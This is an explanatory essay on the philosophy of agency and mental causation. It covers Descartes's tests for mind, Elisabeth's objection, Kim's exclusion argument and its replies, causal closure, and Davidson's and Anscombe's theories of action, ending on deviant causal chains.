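# What makes a physical system an agent, and whether judgement and action can be explained without dualism

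## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

An agent is a system, such as a person, that uses information to act towards goals. Philosophers, and more recently biologists and physicists, have asked what distinguishes agents from other physical objects. They have also asked whether judgement and action can be explained in purely physical terms or require a non-physical mind.

Five cases show the difficulty. A rock rolls down a hill. A thermostat switches a heater on when the room gets too cold and off when it is warm enough. A swimming bacterium changes direction less often while the sugar around it is increasing, so it tends to end up where the food is. A person raises an arm to stop a taxi. A laboratory robot picks an experiment, runs it, and uses the result to pick the next one. All five consist of ordinary matter and, as far as anyone knows, obey the same physical laws. Hardly anyone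 would say that the rock does something in the sense that the person does, but the other three are harder to classify.

The question is hard partly because definitions of agency differ in how much they require. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, starts from the contrast between things that just happen, like the flow of a river, and things that someone does. On his definition, an agent chooses what to do and controls doing it, and the purposes or reasons that guide the choice are its own. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) requires only the capacity to make goal-directed changes to oneself and one's environment, and treats this as a general feature of living things. The bacterium meets this looser definition, but it is much less clear that it chooses anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* also mentions a very broad sense,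 before moving on to narrower ones, in which anything that causes a change acts on something. In that sense the rock is an agent when it flattens a patch of grass, so the term no longer distinguishes agents from other things that cause changes.

### Three questions

It helps to keep three questions apart:

1. Which physical systems are agents?
2. Can a physical account explain what agents do?
3. What justifies anyone in crediting a mechanism with a goal?

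The thermostat shows that these questions are different. An engineer can explain everything it does physically, and people can still disagree about whether it has the goal of keeping the room warm. When a person raises an arm, nobody doubts that the person is an agent with a goal, but people dispute whether a physical explanation of the movement is complete. The robot has an explicit goal in its program, but a designer put it there, and one might wonder whether it is the robot's goal or the designer's. Someone could also describe the rock as seeking the lowest point it can reach and predict its path fairly well on that basis, so a test for agency should require more than a description in terms of goals that happens to fit.

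Goals also imply a standard of success. A bacterium that swims away from its food seems to have gone wrong, whereas a rock that rolls downhill and lodges against a tree has not failed at anything. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, argues that agency has implications about purposes and norms that ordinary causal explanations lack, and that biologists need a naturalistic account of these before the concept is scientifically legitimate. People already describe organisms as having goals without such an account. In the late 1950s the biologist David Rogers filmed a neutrophil, a human immune cell, crawling among red blood cells towards a single bacterium, and the John Templeton Foundation describes the cell as being in pursuit. The description comes easily to people watching, but that leaves open whether the cell has a goal.

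The five cases can even change places from one theory to the next. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory, something is an intentional action if mental states such as desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. The robot might qualify, depending on what it takes to have such states, while the bacterium probably would not. Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a notion of minimal agency in 2009 that reverses the order. For them an agent is a unified entity, distinguishable from its surroundings, that regulates its own dealings with those surroundings in accord with some goal or norm and keeps itself going by metabolism. Bacteria count. Artificial systems, having no metabolism, do not. (Daniel Dennett, for whom success in prediction is the measure both of agency and of mental states, would see no obstacle in principle to counting the robot.)

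Potter argues that the everyday notion of agency comes in degrees. For example, a thief who takes bread because it is the only way to feed a family has less control over the situation than one who takes it for fun, though both are agents. So it may be a mistake to expect a yes or no answer in every case.

### Physicalism, dualism and the terms between them

Physicalism is the view that everything that exists is either physical or determined by the physical facts. The second condition allows for things like the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001). The court does not seem to be identical with any physical object, but physicalism could still be true. For a physicalist, the wish to stop a taxi is nothing over and above what goes on in a body and its surroundings.

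Physicalists can accommodate things like courts by appealing to supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ without a difference in the second. David Lewis's example is a picture made of dots. Two such pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless they differ somewhere in their dots. Similarly, physicalism implies that any world physically identical to this one is identical to it in every respect, minds included. Physicalism therefore requires supervenience, but most philosophers concede that supervenience is too weak to define it, because a dualist could hold that mental facts are of a different kind and yet that the physical facts necessitate them.

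The word "physical" is also hard to define, as Davies (2023) explains in *Let's Get 'Physical'*. If the physical is whatever current physics describes, physicalism is very likely false, because current physics is unlikely to be final. If it is whatever a completed physics would describe, nobody can yet say what physicalism claims, and a completed physics that included minds would make it true but uninteresting. Philosophers call this Hempel's dilemma. Defining the physical by examples, as things like rocks and tables, doesn't solve the problem. If the examples include people, a physicalist account of agency becomes true by definition, and if they don't, some prior idea of the physical has already guided the choice. Most arguments about agents need only a rough definition, on which the physical is mass, charge, forces and what they make up, and the basic ingredients include no wishes or purposes.

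Dualism is the view that minds, or some mental properties, are something over and above the physical. The Encyclopedia of Neuroscience's *Dualism (Property Dualism, Substance dualism)* distinguishes two kinds by what they take to be non-physical. Substance dualism holds that the soul that decides to raise an arm is one thing and the body whose arm goes up is another. Property dualism allows that there may be only the body, including the brain, but holds that the brain's being in pain is not a physical property. Someone can therefore reject souls without being a physicalist.

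Much of the argument between the two camps depends on causal closure, the claim that every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. For example, if an arm's rising has a sufficient cause, then muscle contractions, the nerve signals before them and the brain activity before those provide a sufficient physical cause. Closure in this form allows non-physical causes, but implies that no movement with a sufficient cause needs one. The exclusion argument against thoughts that are distinct from anything physical starts from this implication.

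Multiple realisation means that many different physical states can underlie the same mental or functional state. An old thermostat detects cold with a strip of metal that bends, and a new one uses a chip. Similarly, a person and an octopus can presumably both be hungry, although their nervous systems are very different. This is a difficulty for physicalists who identify each mental property with one physical property, but it is compatible with supervenience.

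Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, that is, by what causes it and what it causes in combination with other states. Hunger, on this view, is whatever state is caused by a lack of food and makes a creature look for food. On the standard theory of agency, the capacity to act intentionally likewise consists in having the right functional organisation. Functionalism does not entail physicalism, because a soul, if there were one, could also play these causal roles. But it lets physicalists explain how different physical states could each be a desire.

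Intentionality is the property of being about something, as the belief that it is raining is about the weather. In this technical sense, fears and beliefs have intentionality as much as intentions do. Davies warns that the usual definition, "directedness towards an object", fits a signpost as well as a cat chasing a bird, so it will not identify minds for anyone who does not already understand what they are. Judgement adds the possibility of error, since someone who judges that a room is cold takes it to be cold and can be wrong. If someone holds a lit match under a thermostat in a freezing room, the heater stays off. A theory of judgement must explain whether the thermostat is mistaken about the room or just responding to the heat that reaches it.

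### The raised arm and the dispute over the soul

An action is something an agent does, as opposed to a movement that happens to it. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains of someone's raising an arm once we take away the arm's upward movement. Something apparently must remain, because a spasm can jerk an arm upwards, or a nurse can lift a sleeping patient's arm, and in neither case has the arm's owner raised it.

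A substance dualist can say that raising an arm is the arm's movement plus an act of the soul. A physicalist has to either find what is added among other physical facts, such as what happened in the brain beforehand, or deny that raising an arm is a movement plus something else.

René Descartes gave substance dualism its classic form, and one of his arguments for it was about machines. In Part V of the *Discourse on Method* (1637), he proposed two tests for telling a machine in human shape from a real human being. Both appear with the French text in the University of Pittsburgh's *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*. The first test is flexible use of language. Descartes allowed that a machine might ask what you want when touched in one place and cry out that you are hurting it when touched in another. But he thought it inconceivable that a machine could vary its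 words enough to respond to the meaning of whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest human being can. The second test is the ability to act in any situation. A machine might do some things better than any person, but it would fail at others, and those failures would reveal that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from understanding. Descartes argued that reason is a "universal instrument", while mechanical parts need a particular arrangement for each action, and no machine could have enough arrangements for all the situations of life.

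This argument depends on the premise that no machine could have so many arrangements. Descartes called this "morally impossible", meaning impossible in practice but not contradictory, so one physical mechanism that could cope with open-ended variety would defeat the argument. Language models now respond to the meaning of most of what people type, so his language test no longer gives a reason to think that flexible speech requires something non-physical. This doesn't settle whether the models understand what they produce. Descartes devised the tests to expose machines and didn't say what passing them would prove.

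The tests also require human reason. Descartes held that animals fail them, even animals that do particular tasks better than people, just as a clock measures time better than people do. The bacterium and the thermostat would fail too. If the bacterium is nevertheless an agent, something can be an agent without a mind in Descartes's sense.

The best-known objection to Descartes's positive view came from Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia in a letter of May 1643, which Jonathan Bennett has modernised in *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2009). She asked how the soul, if it is only a thinking substance, can affect the bodily "spirits" (the parts of the body that were supposed to set the limbs in motion) and so bring about voluntary actions. How a thing moves seems to depend on how hard and in what manner it is pushed, and on the surface and shape of whatever pushes it. Pushing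 requires contact, and surface and shape require extension, that is, taking up space. The soul as Descartes describes it is immaterial and has no extension, so Elisabeth could not see how it could touch anything.

Descartes replied that she was applying the wrong notion. He held that people have one basic notion for bodies, another for the soul and a third for the union of the two, and that they go wrong when they try to understand how the soul moves the body on the model of one body moving another. He compared the soul to the weight of a rock, which philosophers used to think of as a real quality, distinct from the rock, that carried it towards the centre of the earth. They found this easy to grasp without imagining the quality pressing on the rock like a hand. Descartes thought the idea was false of weight, but that people had it for conceiving how the soul moves the body.

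Elisabeth was not persuaded. She asked why that account of weight, which Descartes himself had promised to show was mistaken in his physics, should make anyone more confident that an immaterial thing can move a body. She wrote that she would find it easier to concede matter and extension to the soul. She also objected that a soul that can supposedly exist without the body can lose its power of reasoning because of some "vaporous condition" of the body, which is odd if the two have nothing in common. Descartes conceded a good deal in his next letter. He wrote that people learn about the union of soul and body from the senses and ordinary life, and that the intellect grasps it only obscurely. He added that the mind cannot clearly conceive the distinctness and the union at the same time, because that would mean conceiving soul and body as both two things and one.

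Elisabeth's objection assumes what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Elisabeth, Princess of Bohemia* calls a mechanist account of causation, which in her version means that bodies are moved by pushing. Newton's gravity, which acts across empty space, soon made that assumption look too narrow, and a dualist today can reply that some causal relations are basic. But closure raises her question again. Even if a soul could move a body, it is hard to see what the soul would contribute if what happens in the nerves and muscles already has sufficient physical causes.

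Whether a system has conscious experience is a further question. We might fully explain how a bacterium or a laboratory robot judges and acts without knowing whether it feels like anything to be one. Similarly, a property dualist about pain can accept a wholly physical explanation of why an arm went up. Someone might hold that nothing without experience can really judge, so that an account of judgement must also cover experience, but that position needs an argument.

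### What could count as evidence

Philosophical argument bears on all three questions, mostly by showing that certain claims cannot all be true together, or that a definition counts a rock as an agent. It cannot establish on its own whether closure holds, because that depends partly on physics and partly on how nervous systems work. Physicists can work out what any system must do, and how much energy it must use, to store information and select among options. Brain recordings can show what activity comes before a movement, and interventions can show what activity the movement depends on. Both kinds of work bear on whether there is a physical explanation of what agents do, but their results alone don't identify which of the events is the judgement.

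Mathematical criteria and theorems can help determine which systems are agents and when it is right to attribute a goal to a system. A criterion lets us calculate whether a system counts as an agent, and a theorem can settle questions such as whether two different goals could produce exactly the same behaviour. The results are only as good as the definitions they use, and a proof cannot show that a definition captures what people mean by agency.

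In some experiments, people watch things move and report what they see. The results show which cues lead people to attribute goals to those things. People can attribute goals wrongly, so the experiments don't directly show when doing so is justified, but they identify cues whose reliability we can then check. Observations of organisms and machines supply the cases that an account of agency has to fit. A bacterium, for example, can find food without a nervous system, but this counts for or against its being an agent only once we have said what agency requires.

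## Arguments on whether thoughts can cause movements

Princess Elisabeth asked how a soul could move a body. Physicalists don't believe in souls, but they have a related problem. Most think that a person's arm goes up because she wants a taxi, and also that activity in her brain and nerves is enough to raise it, so it is not obvious what the wanting adds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) describes the problem as how something mental could be a cause "qua mental", meaning because it is a wish or a belief and not only because it is also a brain event.

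### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into an argument against non-reductive physicalism. This is the popular view that mental properties supervene on physical properties and have effects, but are not identical to physical properties. For the raised arm, the argument goes like this:

1. The wish for a taxi is distinct from every physical state of the person.
2. The arm's rising has a sufficient physical cause, such as a pattern of brain activity just beforehand.
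3. If an event has a sufficient cause at a given time, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at that time, unless two independent causes overdetermine it.
4. Wishes and brain activity do not systematically overdetermine movements.
5. Therefore, the wish does not cause the arm to rise.

Premise 3 is the exclusion principle. Kim's usual wording was that no event can have more than one sufficient cause at a time, except in cases of overdetermination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* explains that the argument needs the stronger wording in Premise 3, because a wish that was only a partial cause would satisfy Kim's version. The words "at that time" allow a nerve signal and the muscle contraction it causes to both be sufficient causes of a movement, since they occur at different times.

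An event is overdetermined when it has two independent causes and either would have been enough, as when a house burns down because someone drops a lit match in the rubbish just as lightning strikes the roof. Kim held that wishes and brain activity do not cause movements in this way, because the brain activity necessitates the wish and so the two are not independent. If they were, every deliberate movement would have two sufficient causes that happened to coincide, which is hard to believe.

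Kim extended the argument to thoughts that cause other thoughts. Suppose a person's belief that she is late causes her to want a taxi. This desire supervenes on some brain state, and Kim argued that the belief can cause the desire only by causing that brain state. But the brain state underlying the belief is already sufficient for that second brain state, so the belief again contributes nothing. In *The "Supervenience Argument"*, Marras and Yli-Vakkuri reconstruct this version and find that it relies on the principle that if a thought causes something, whatever the thought supervenes on causes it too. They find that the argument does not need causal closure as a premise, so a physicalist who accepts the principle can't avoid the conclusion by doubting closure.

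Trenton Merricks writes in his *Review of Kim* that, on Kim's argument, either mental events reduce to physical events or they have no influence on the physical world. The second option is epiphenomenalism. Kim did not draw this conclusion about thoughts, and few philosophers accept it. One objection comes from Donald Davidson. A student may have two reasons for asking a question, to impress the teacher and to learn the answer, but ask only for the second. It is hard to say what this means unless the second reason caused the student to ask. Another objection is that knowledge seems to require that people believe conclusions because of their premises. A machine that prints random syllogisms will eventually print a valid one, but that doesn't mean it knows the conclusion.

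Another, weaker argument is that natural selection would not have favoured mental states without effects. Frank Jackson replied that polar bears have heavy coats only because selection favoured warm coats, and warm coats are heavy. Similarly, thoughts without effects could have been a by-product of useful brains.

The exclusion argument may prove too much. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri note that it applies equally to biological or chemical properties, so if it is sound and these properties are not identical to physical ones, a heart's beating doesn't move blood. Kim thought that most such properties reduce to physical ones once we define them by their causal roles. He thought the same of beliefs and intentions, and made an exception only for the felt quality of experience.

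### Thoughts as physical events

Identity theorists reject premise 1. If wanting a taxi is identical to a certain pattern of brain activity, the two are a single cause and cannot compete. The main difficulty is multiple realisation. If hunger were identical to a particular human neural pattern, an octopus that lacks the pattern could not be hungry.

In *The myth of non-reductive materialism* (1989), Kim argued that multiple realisation is compatible with reducing mental properties to physical ones separately for each species. Hunger in humans would be one physical property and hunger in octopuses another, much as temperature is one thing in a gas and another in a vacuum filled with radiation. But then humans and octopuses share no single property, hunger, that explains why both look for food. The same problem can arise within a species, or even within one person. Someone may believe from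 the age of three that a certain cereal tastes good, while the neural details underlying the belief change over the years. An identity theorist can respond by choosing a coarser physical property that stays the same while the details vary, but would need to show that such a property exists.

Davidson's anomalous monism denies only part of premise 1. In "Mental Events" (1970), he accepted three claims: mental events cause physical events, causes and effects always fall under strict laws, and there are no strict laws about mental events described as mental. He reconciled these apparently inconsistent claims by saying that every mental event that interacts with physical events is itself a physical event, and falls under a strict law when described physically. He illustrated this with a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper and a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another. The hurricane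 may have caused the catastrophe, although no law connects events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13. Likewise, no strict law connects wanting taxis with raising arms, but a particular event of wanting a taxi can still cause an arm to rise.

Kim objected that this makes the mental irrelevant. If an event causes what it does because of the laws it falls under, and all the strict laws are physical, then only its physical properties affect what it causes. Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. The sounds have a meaning, but it has nothing to do with why the glass breaks. Similarly, the wish might be a cause, but the fact that it is a wish for a taxi would make no difference.

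Davidson replied in 1993 that causation relates events however we describe them, so it makes no sense to ask which of an event's properties make it cause another. He added that mental properties matter because they supervene on physical ones: a change in what someone wants requires some physical change, which can alter what happens next. This establishes that the wish, as an event, is a cause. But people who explain a raised arm by a wish for a taxi usually also mean that the arm would have stayed down without that wish, and Davidson's account of events does not guarantee this.

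Kim's view of events is also disputed. He takes an event to be an object's having a property at a time, so two properties make two events. A mental event can then be identical to a physical event, as Davidson claims, only if the two properties are identical too. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri argue that this begs the question against non-reductive physicalists. They have a point, but the soprano objection still stands, because it concerns which properties of a single event matter causally.

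### Causes that make a difference

Several replies accept that thoughts are distinct from brain states and reject premise 3. Stephen Yablo's 1992 reply uses the example of a pigeon trained to peck at all red things and nothing else. The pigeon sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's being crimson is sufficient for the pecking, and anything crimson is red, so the exclusion principle implies that the redness is not a cause. That seems wrong, because the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet target too. Yablo argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to bring it about but no more specific than necessary. He thought that a mental state is related to its underlying neural state roughly as red is to crimson, so the mental state can be the better candidate for the cause of an action.

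The comparison with red and crimson may not carry over to wishes and brain states, because anything crimson must be red as a matter of logic, whereas many physicalists think that a brain state necessitates a wish only in worlds like ours. A critic can also say that crimson did cause the pecking, and that proportionality only determines which cause is more helpful to mention.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defends interventionism, a general theory of causation on which thoughts look much like any other cause. On this theory, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention changes X without affecting Y by any other route. A barometer's reading falls when a storm approaches, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring on a storm, so the reading is not a cause of the storm. If a friend offers a lift to someone about to hail a taxi, she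 stops wanting the taxi and does not raise her arm, so her desire seems to be a cause of the movement.

Michael Baumgartner objected in 2009 that changing someone's mind is never an intervention in Woodward's sense. A wish to move an arm supervenes on brain activity, so nobody can change the wish without changing the brain activity, which is itself a cause of the movement. The change therefore also affects the arm through the brain activity, by a route that bypasses the wish. An experimenter would normally block that route by holding the brain activity fixed, but then the wish could not change either. So nobody can intervene on wishes with respect to movements, and by Woodward's definition wishes do not cause movements.

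Woodward answered that the rule about holding other causes fixed applies only to things that can vary independently. Total cholesterol, for instance, includes high-density and low-density cholesterol. No trial could change the total while holding all its components constant, and that shouldn't count as a flaw in the trial. He amended the definition so that an intervention on a wish may also change whatever the wish supervenes on. Baumgartner replied that no experiment can then distinguish a wish that causes a movement from an idle wish that accompanies the brain activity causing it. This seems right, but it means that experiments don't support the view that wishes are idle either.

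The cholesterol example also shows a limit. A rise in total cholesterol is bad for the heart if low-density cholesterol has risen, but may not be if high-density cholesterol has, so it is hard to say what effect raising the total has. If different ways of having the same wish led to different movements, it would be just as hard to say what effect the wish has.

In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies treat a cause as a difference-maker. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if, in all relevantly similar situations, G is present when F is present and absent when F is absent. Suppose that patients can take 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 mg of a drug, and that any dose of 150 mg or more cures them. If a patient takes 150 mg and recovers, the difference-maker was a dose of at least 150 mg. It was not a dose above 50 mg, because 100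 mg is above 50 mg and doesn't cure anyone. Nor was it a dose of exactly 150 mg, because without it the patient might have taken 200 mg and recovered anyway.

Their main case, which they take from Woodward, is an experiment in which Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded from neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing give the same average, so different patterns of firing in individual neurons can carry the same intention.

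A monkey's intention to reach might be carried by either of two slightly different patterns of neural firing, N1 and N2. If N1 carries it on one occasion and the monkey reaches, the intention makes a difference to the movement, because the monkey reaches when it has the intention and doesn't when it lacks it. N1 is sufficient for the movement but doesn't make the difference to it. Had N1 been absent, the most similar alternative is that a few neurons would have fired slightly differently, so that N2 carried the intention, and the monkey would still have reached. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

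The result reverses when the movement depends on the details. If the trainer teaches the pigeon to peck only at crimson, the target's redness no longer makes the difference. Likewise, if N1, N2 and N3 all carry the same intention but the monkey makes a very specific movement only when N1 occurs, the cause is N1 and not the intention. Both can be causes if the intention would not easily have occurred without N1 and the arm would have stayed still had another pattern carried the intention. List and Menzies conclude that nobody can settle by reflection alone whether causes at one level exclude causes at the other, because the answer depends on the system.

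The argument depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. If the nearest situation without N1 were one where the monkey had no intention, N1 would make a difference after all. List and Menzies defend their choice of similar situations by appealing to how people judge causes. David Lewis gives an example in which he writes a reference that gets one candidate a job. A second candidate therefore moves to a distant city, marries there and has descendants, who eventually die. Without the letter, those descendants would never have lived or died, but hardly anyone would say that the letter caused their deaths, because so many small changes would have broken the chain of events. People expect a cause to have its effect even under slightly different conditions, including slight differences in which neurons fire.

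Kim instead thought that a cause produces its effect, and that this takes more than the effect depending on the cause. List and Menzies complain that nobody has explained what production is. If it means only that the cause reliably suffices for the effect, then a man who takes contraceptive pills thereby produces his not getting pregnant. This is a good objection to sufficiency as an account of causation, but less clearly one to production, since someone could explain production as a physical process linking cause to effect, and such a process runs from the neurons to the arm.

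But the exclusion argument works only if "cause" means the same thing in every premise. If a cause is a sufficient condition, premise 2 is plausible but premise 3 is not, because one event can have many overlapping sufficient conditions. If a cause is something that makes a difference to whether an event happens, the brain pattern in premise 2 may not be a cause. Both premises look most plausible if to cause an event is to produce it, so the argument depends largely on whether Kim's defenders can say what production is.

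The problem can also be posed in terms of explanation rather than production. One of the claims that generate it, according to Weslake's *Exclusion Excluded* (2024), is that every event has a complete causal explanation in terms of physical properties. Mental explanations may then seem unnecessary. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List imagines asking one taxi driver to go to Victoria Station and another, the next day, to go to King's Cross. A full physical account of each journey would be extremely complicated and would not easily reveal what the two have in common, which is that each driver understood the request and intended to fulfil it. This is a good reason to keep mental explanations, though it doesn't show that mental properties are distinct from physical ones.

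The same caution applies to difference-making. In *My brain made me do it*, List and Menzies (2017) apply their reply to arguments against free will. A summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, recounts their example of a flask that breaks when the water inside it boils. The exact motions of the molecules were sufficient to break the flask, but slightly different motions would also have amounted to boiling and broken it, so the boiling made the difference. But boiling is a physical property, and so is the distinctive pattern of average firing rates that goes with each intention in the monkeys. An identity theorist can therefore accept the whole analysis and say that the intention is that pattern. List and Menzies do not rule this out. On either view the intention causes the movement, and the remaining dispute is whether all the creatures and machines that could have the same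 intention have anything physical in common.

### Closure and conservation

Closure is usually seen as a threat to dualists, but some accept it. List and Stoljar (2017), in *Does the exclusion argument put any pressure on dualism?*, argue that the exclusion principle can be read in two ways, depending on what "distinct" means. On one reading a dualist can deny the principle, and on the other the argument is not persuasive. For example, if "distinct" just means "not identical", Yablo's pigeon gives a reason to doubt the principle.

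Sophie Gibb has proposed that mental events work by double prevention, meaning that they stop something that would otherwise have stopped the brain from moving the arm. On this view, the sufficient cause of the movement is in the brain. Buckareff and Hawkins examine whether this is enough for people to be agents who produce their actions. One reason for doubt is that removing an obstacle to a movement may not count as producing it, just as someone who unlocks a gate lets the horse out but does not make it run.

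Other dualists deny closure, and some of the evidence against their view comes from physiology. Neuroscientists have traced many kinds of behaviour to processes in particular parts of the brain, and have found no step that needed a non-physical cause. In the 1890s Max Rubner kept dogs in a calorimeter and found that the heat they gave off matched the energy released from their food to within about one per cent. His result is evidence against a vital force that powers the body, but weaker evidence against a soul that nudges a few neurons, because such a nudge would need far less than one per cent of a dog's energy.

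The rest of the case comes from conservation laws. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes held that the total of mass times speed stays constant, and that the mind can change the direction in which bodies move without changing their speed. Leibniz then showed that the conserved quantity is momentum, which includes direction, so a mind that changed a body's direction would change the total momentum. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz added the conservation of energy. If the total energy of the physical world never changes, it seems that a soul cannot move a body.

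E. J. Lowe and, more recently, the philosopher of physics Brian Pitts have replied that this assumes what it sets out to prove. The energy of a system is constant only if nothing outside the system acts on it. In general, the change in energy equals the work done from outside:

E(later) − E(earlier) = W

A physicist can conclude that the brain's energy balances without a soul only by first assuming that no soul contributes to W. Pitts argues this from Noether's theorem, which connects conservation laws to symmetries. Energy is conserved if the laws governing a system do not change over time. An influence that varied with a person's decisions would break that symmetry where it acted, so energy would not be conserved there, though it would be everywhere else. Interacting souls are therefore incompatible with energy conservation in the brain, but saying so only restates the dualist's view.

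This reply removes a proof that souls can't act, but it gives no positive reason to think that they do. Conservation has held wherever physicists have tested it carefully, which is inductive evidence that it holds in brains too. Pitts has also argued that general relativity makes dualism harder to defend, because Einstein's equations require the energy and momentum of matter to balance locally, and in the simplest models any outside influence has to be zero. Barbara Montero, in *Varieties of Causal Closure*, still thinks closure is difficult to argue for, so a physicalist should treat it as a well-supported hypothesis rather than a law of physics.

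Randomness in the brain would not easily explain how a soul could affect the body. Physicalists can restate closure so that physical conditions fix the probability of every physical event instead of the event itself. A soul that influenced which channels opened in a neuron's membrane would make some of them open more or less often than those probabilities allow. A dualist who denies closure must therefore hold that such a discrepancy exists somewhere in the brain, and no physiologist has found one.

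## Arguments on what makes a movement an action

If wishes can cause movements, they might also explain what makes a movement an action. The core idea of the causal theory of action is that a person raises her arm when her wish makes it go up, and has a spasm when something else does. Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the arm's going up from the person's raising it. On the causal theory, the answer is the movement's origin.

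### Reasons as causes

Donald Davidson set out the theory in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first paper in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not cause anything, and Davidson did more than anyone to change their minds.

Davidson held that anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind. The favourable attitude might be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. He called this attitude and the belief together the primary reason. For example, a woman who wants to stop a taxi and believes that raising her arm will stop one has a primary reason to raise it. Davidson also claimed that the primary reason causes the action.

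Davidson argued for this claim with the example of a student who had two reasons to ask a question but asked for only one of them. The reason the student acted on seems to differ from the other only in having caused him to ask. Davidson admitted that his argument rested partly on the lack of alternatives, since nobody else had explained what "because" means in "he asked because he wanted to learn the answer".

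A. I. Melden gave the example of a driver who raises his arm before a turn. Melden thought we understand the movement once we see it as signalling, which means seeing it in a setting of roads and traffic rules. Davidson agreed that redescribing a movement in this way explains it, but he pointed out that the setting does not determine why the arm went up. The driver may be approaching a turn, know that he ought to signal and know how, but raise his arm to wave to someone instead.

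The theory also has to cover things people do by accident. A man flips a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler outside. For Davidson this is one action with four descriptions, and the man does it intentionally under the first but not under the last. Davidson counts an event as someone's action if he did it intentionally under at least one description. So if an officer presses a button to torpedo the *Bismarck*, thinking it is the *Tirpitz*, sinking the *Bismarck* is his action because he pressed the button intentionally. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but sinking it would not have been his action.

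### Anscombe's question

Elizabeth Anscombe had already proposed a different account in *Intention* (1957), a book that Millgram (2026) describes as primarily about what it is to do something on purpose. She held that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. If someone asks a man why he is moving his arm up and down, he may say that he is pumping water. If they then ask why he is pumping, he may say that he is filling the house's tank. The question still applies if he says "no particular reason", but not if he was unaware of moving his arm or learned of it only by watching himself.

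Anscombe accepted that thoughts can cause movements. In one of her examples, a man knocks a cup off a table because he thinks he sees a face at the window and jumps. He can say what caused the movement, but the face was not his reason for knocking over the cup. She explained what makes an action intentional by the order of purposes that an agent's answers bring out when he is asked why he is acting, and denied that it is an extra feature inside him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related view, that the purposive side of acting with an intention cannot be reduced to causal guidance by reasons.

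None of this requires anything non-physical. A physicalist can say that whether the question applies depends on what the man does, knows and would say, and that physical facts determine all three. But Anscombe did not reduce action to anything simpler. She acknowledged that the relevant sense of "Why?" and the idea of a reason for acting have to be explained together.

The student with two reasons is a harder case for Anscombe than for Davidson. If someone asks him why he asked his question, he may sincerely but mistakenly say that he did it to learn the answer. So what he says can't be what makes it true that he acted on one reason and not the other. A follower of Anscombe could look at the rest of his behaviour, such as whether he also looks things up when there is no teacher to impress. But that is very close to asking which reason made the difference, and so to asking about causes.

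### When the right cause works in the wrong way

Davidson himself found the main difficulty for the causal theory, now called the problem of deviant causal chains. "Freedom to Act" (1973) discusses two examples. In the first, which Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone to kill him. The shot misses widely but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man's desire to kill the victim led him to fire the shot that caused the death, yet it seems wrong to say that he killed the victim intentionally. David Armstrong suggested that for the killing to be intentional, events must roughly follow the course the agent had reasoned they would, from the trigger to the bullet to the wound. This condition at least explains why the killing in Bennett's example does not seem intentional.

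In the second example, the causal chain goes wrong before the agent has done anything. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. This wish and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They give him a reason to let go and cause his hand to open, but he has not let go intentionally. Requiring that they first make him want to loosen his hold doesn't help, because that desire could unnerve him too. Davidson concluded that reasons must cause an action "in the right way", but despaired of spelling out what the right way is.

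He thought that the theory could still be right about what exists, despite this failure. Even if nobody can define acting with an intention, it may involve only attitudes, movements and causal relations between them, with no mysterious acts of will. Physicalists need that claim more than they need a definition. But it is hard to assess while "in the right way" remains unexplained, because someone could always say that the right way is the one in which the agent takes part.

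Davidson first treated talk of an intention as a way of talking about desires, beliefs and actions. By 1978 he thought intending is a state in its own right, because someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything about it. Most attempts to repair the theory now start from this state.

### Plans, content and outside interference

According to *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025), part of the problem is that the mental cause is merely "ballistic", meaning that it sets off the movement and then plays no further part in it. Most causal theorists therefore require an intention, with a plan as its content, that sustains and guides the movement until it is finished. A woman hailing a taxi stretches higher if a van blocks the driver's view and lowers her arm when the taxi stops. The climber's trembling hand makes no such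 adjustments. The intention must also correct departures from the plan, because an intention to let go that merely persisted could keep the climber trembling until the rope was gone.

A related repair requires the movement to be sensitive to the content of the intention. The climber's nerves might have opened his hands in exactly the same way if he had wanted to let the rope out slowly, or to let go with only his left hand, whereas the woman's other arm would have gone up if she had intended to raise that one. This kind of dependence requires nothing non-physical, but the test works only if a physical state can have content.

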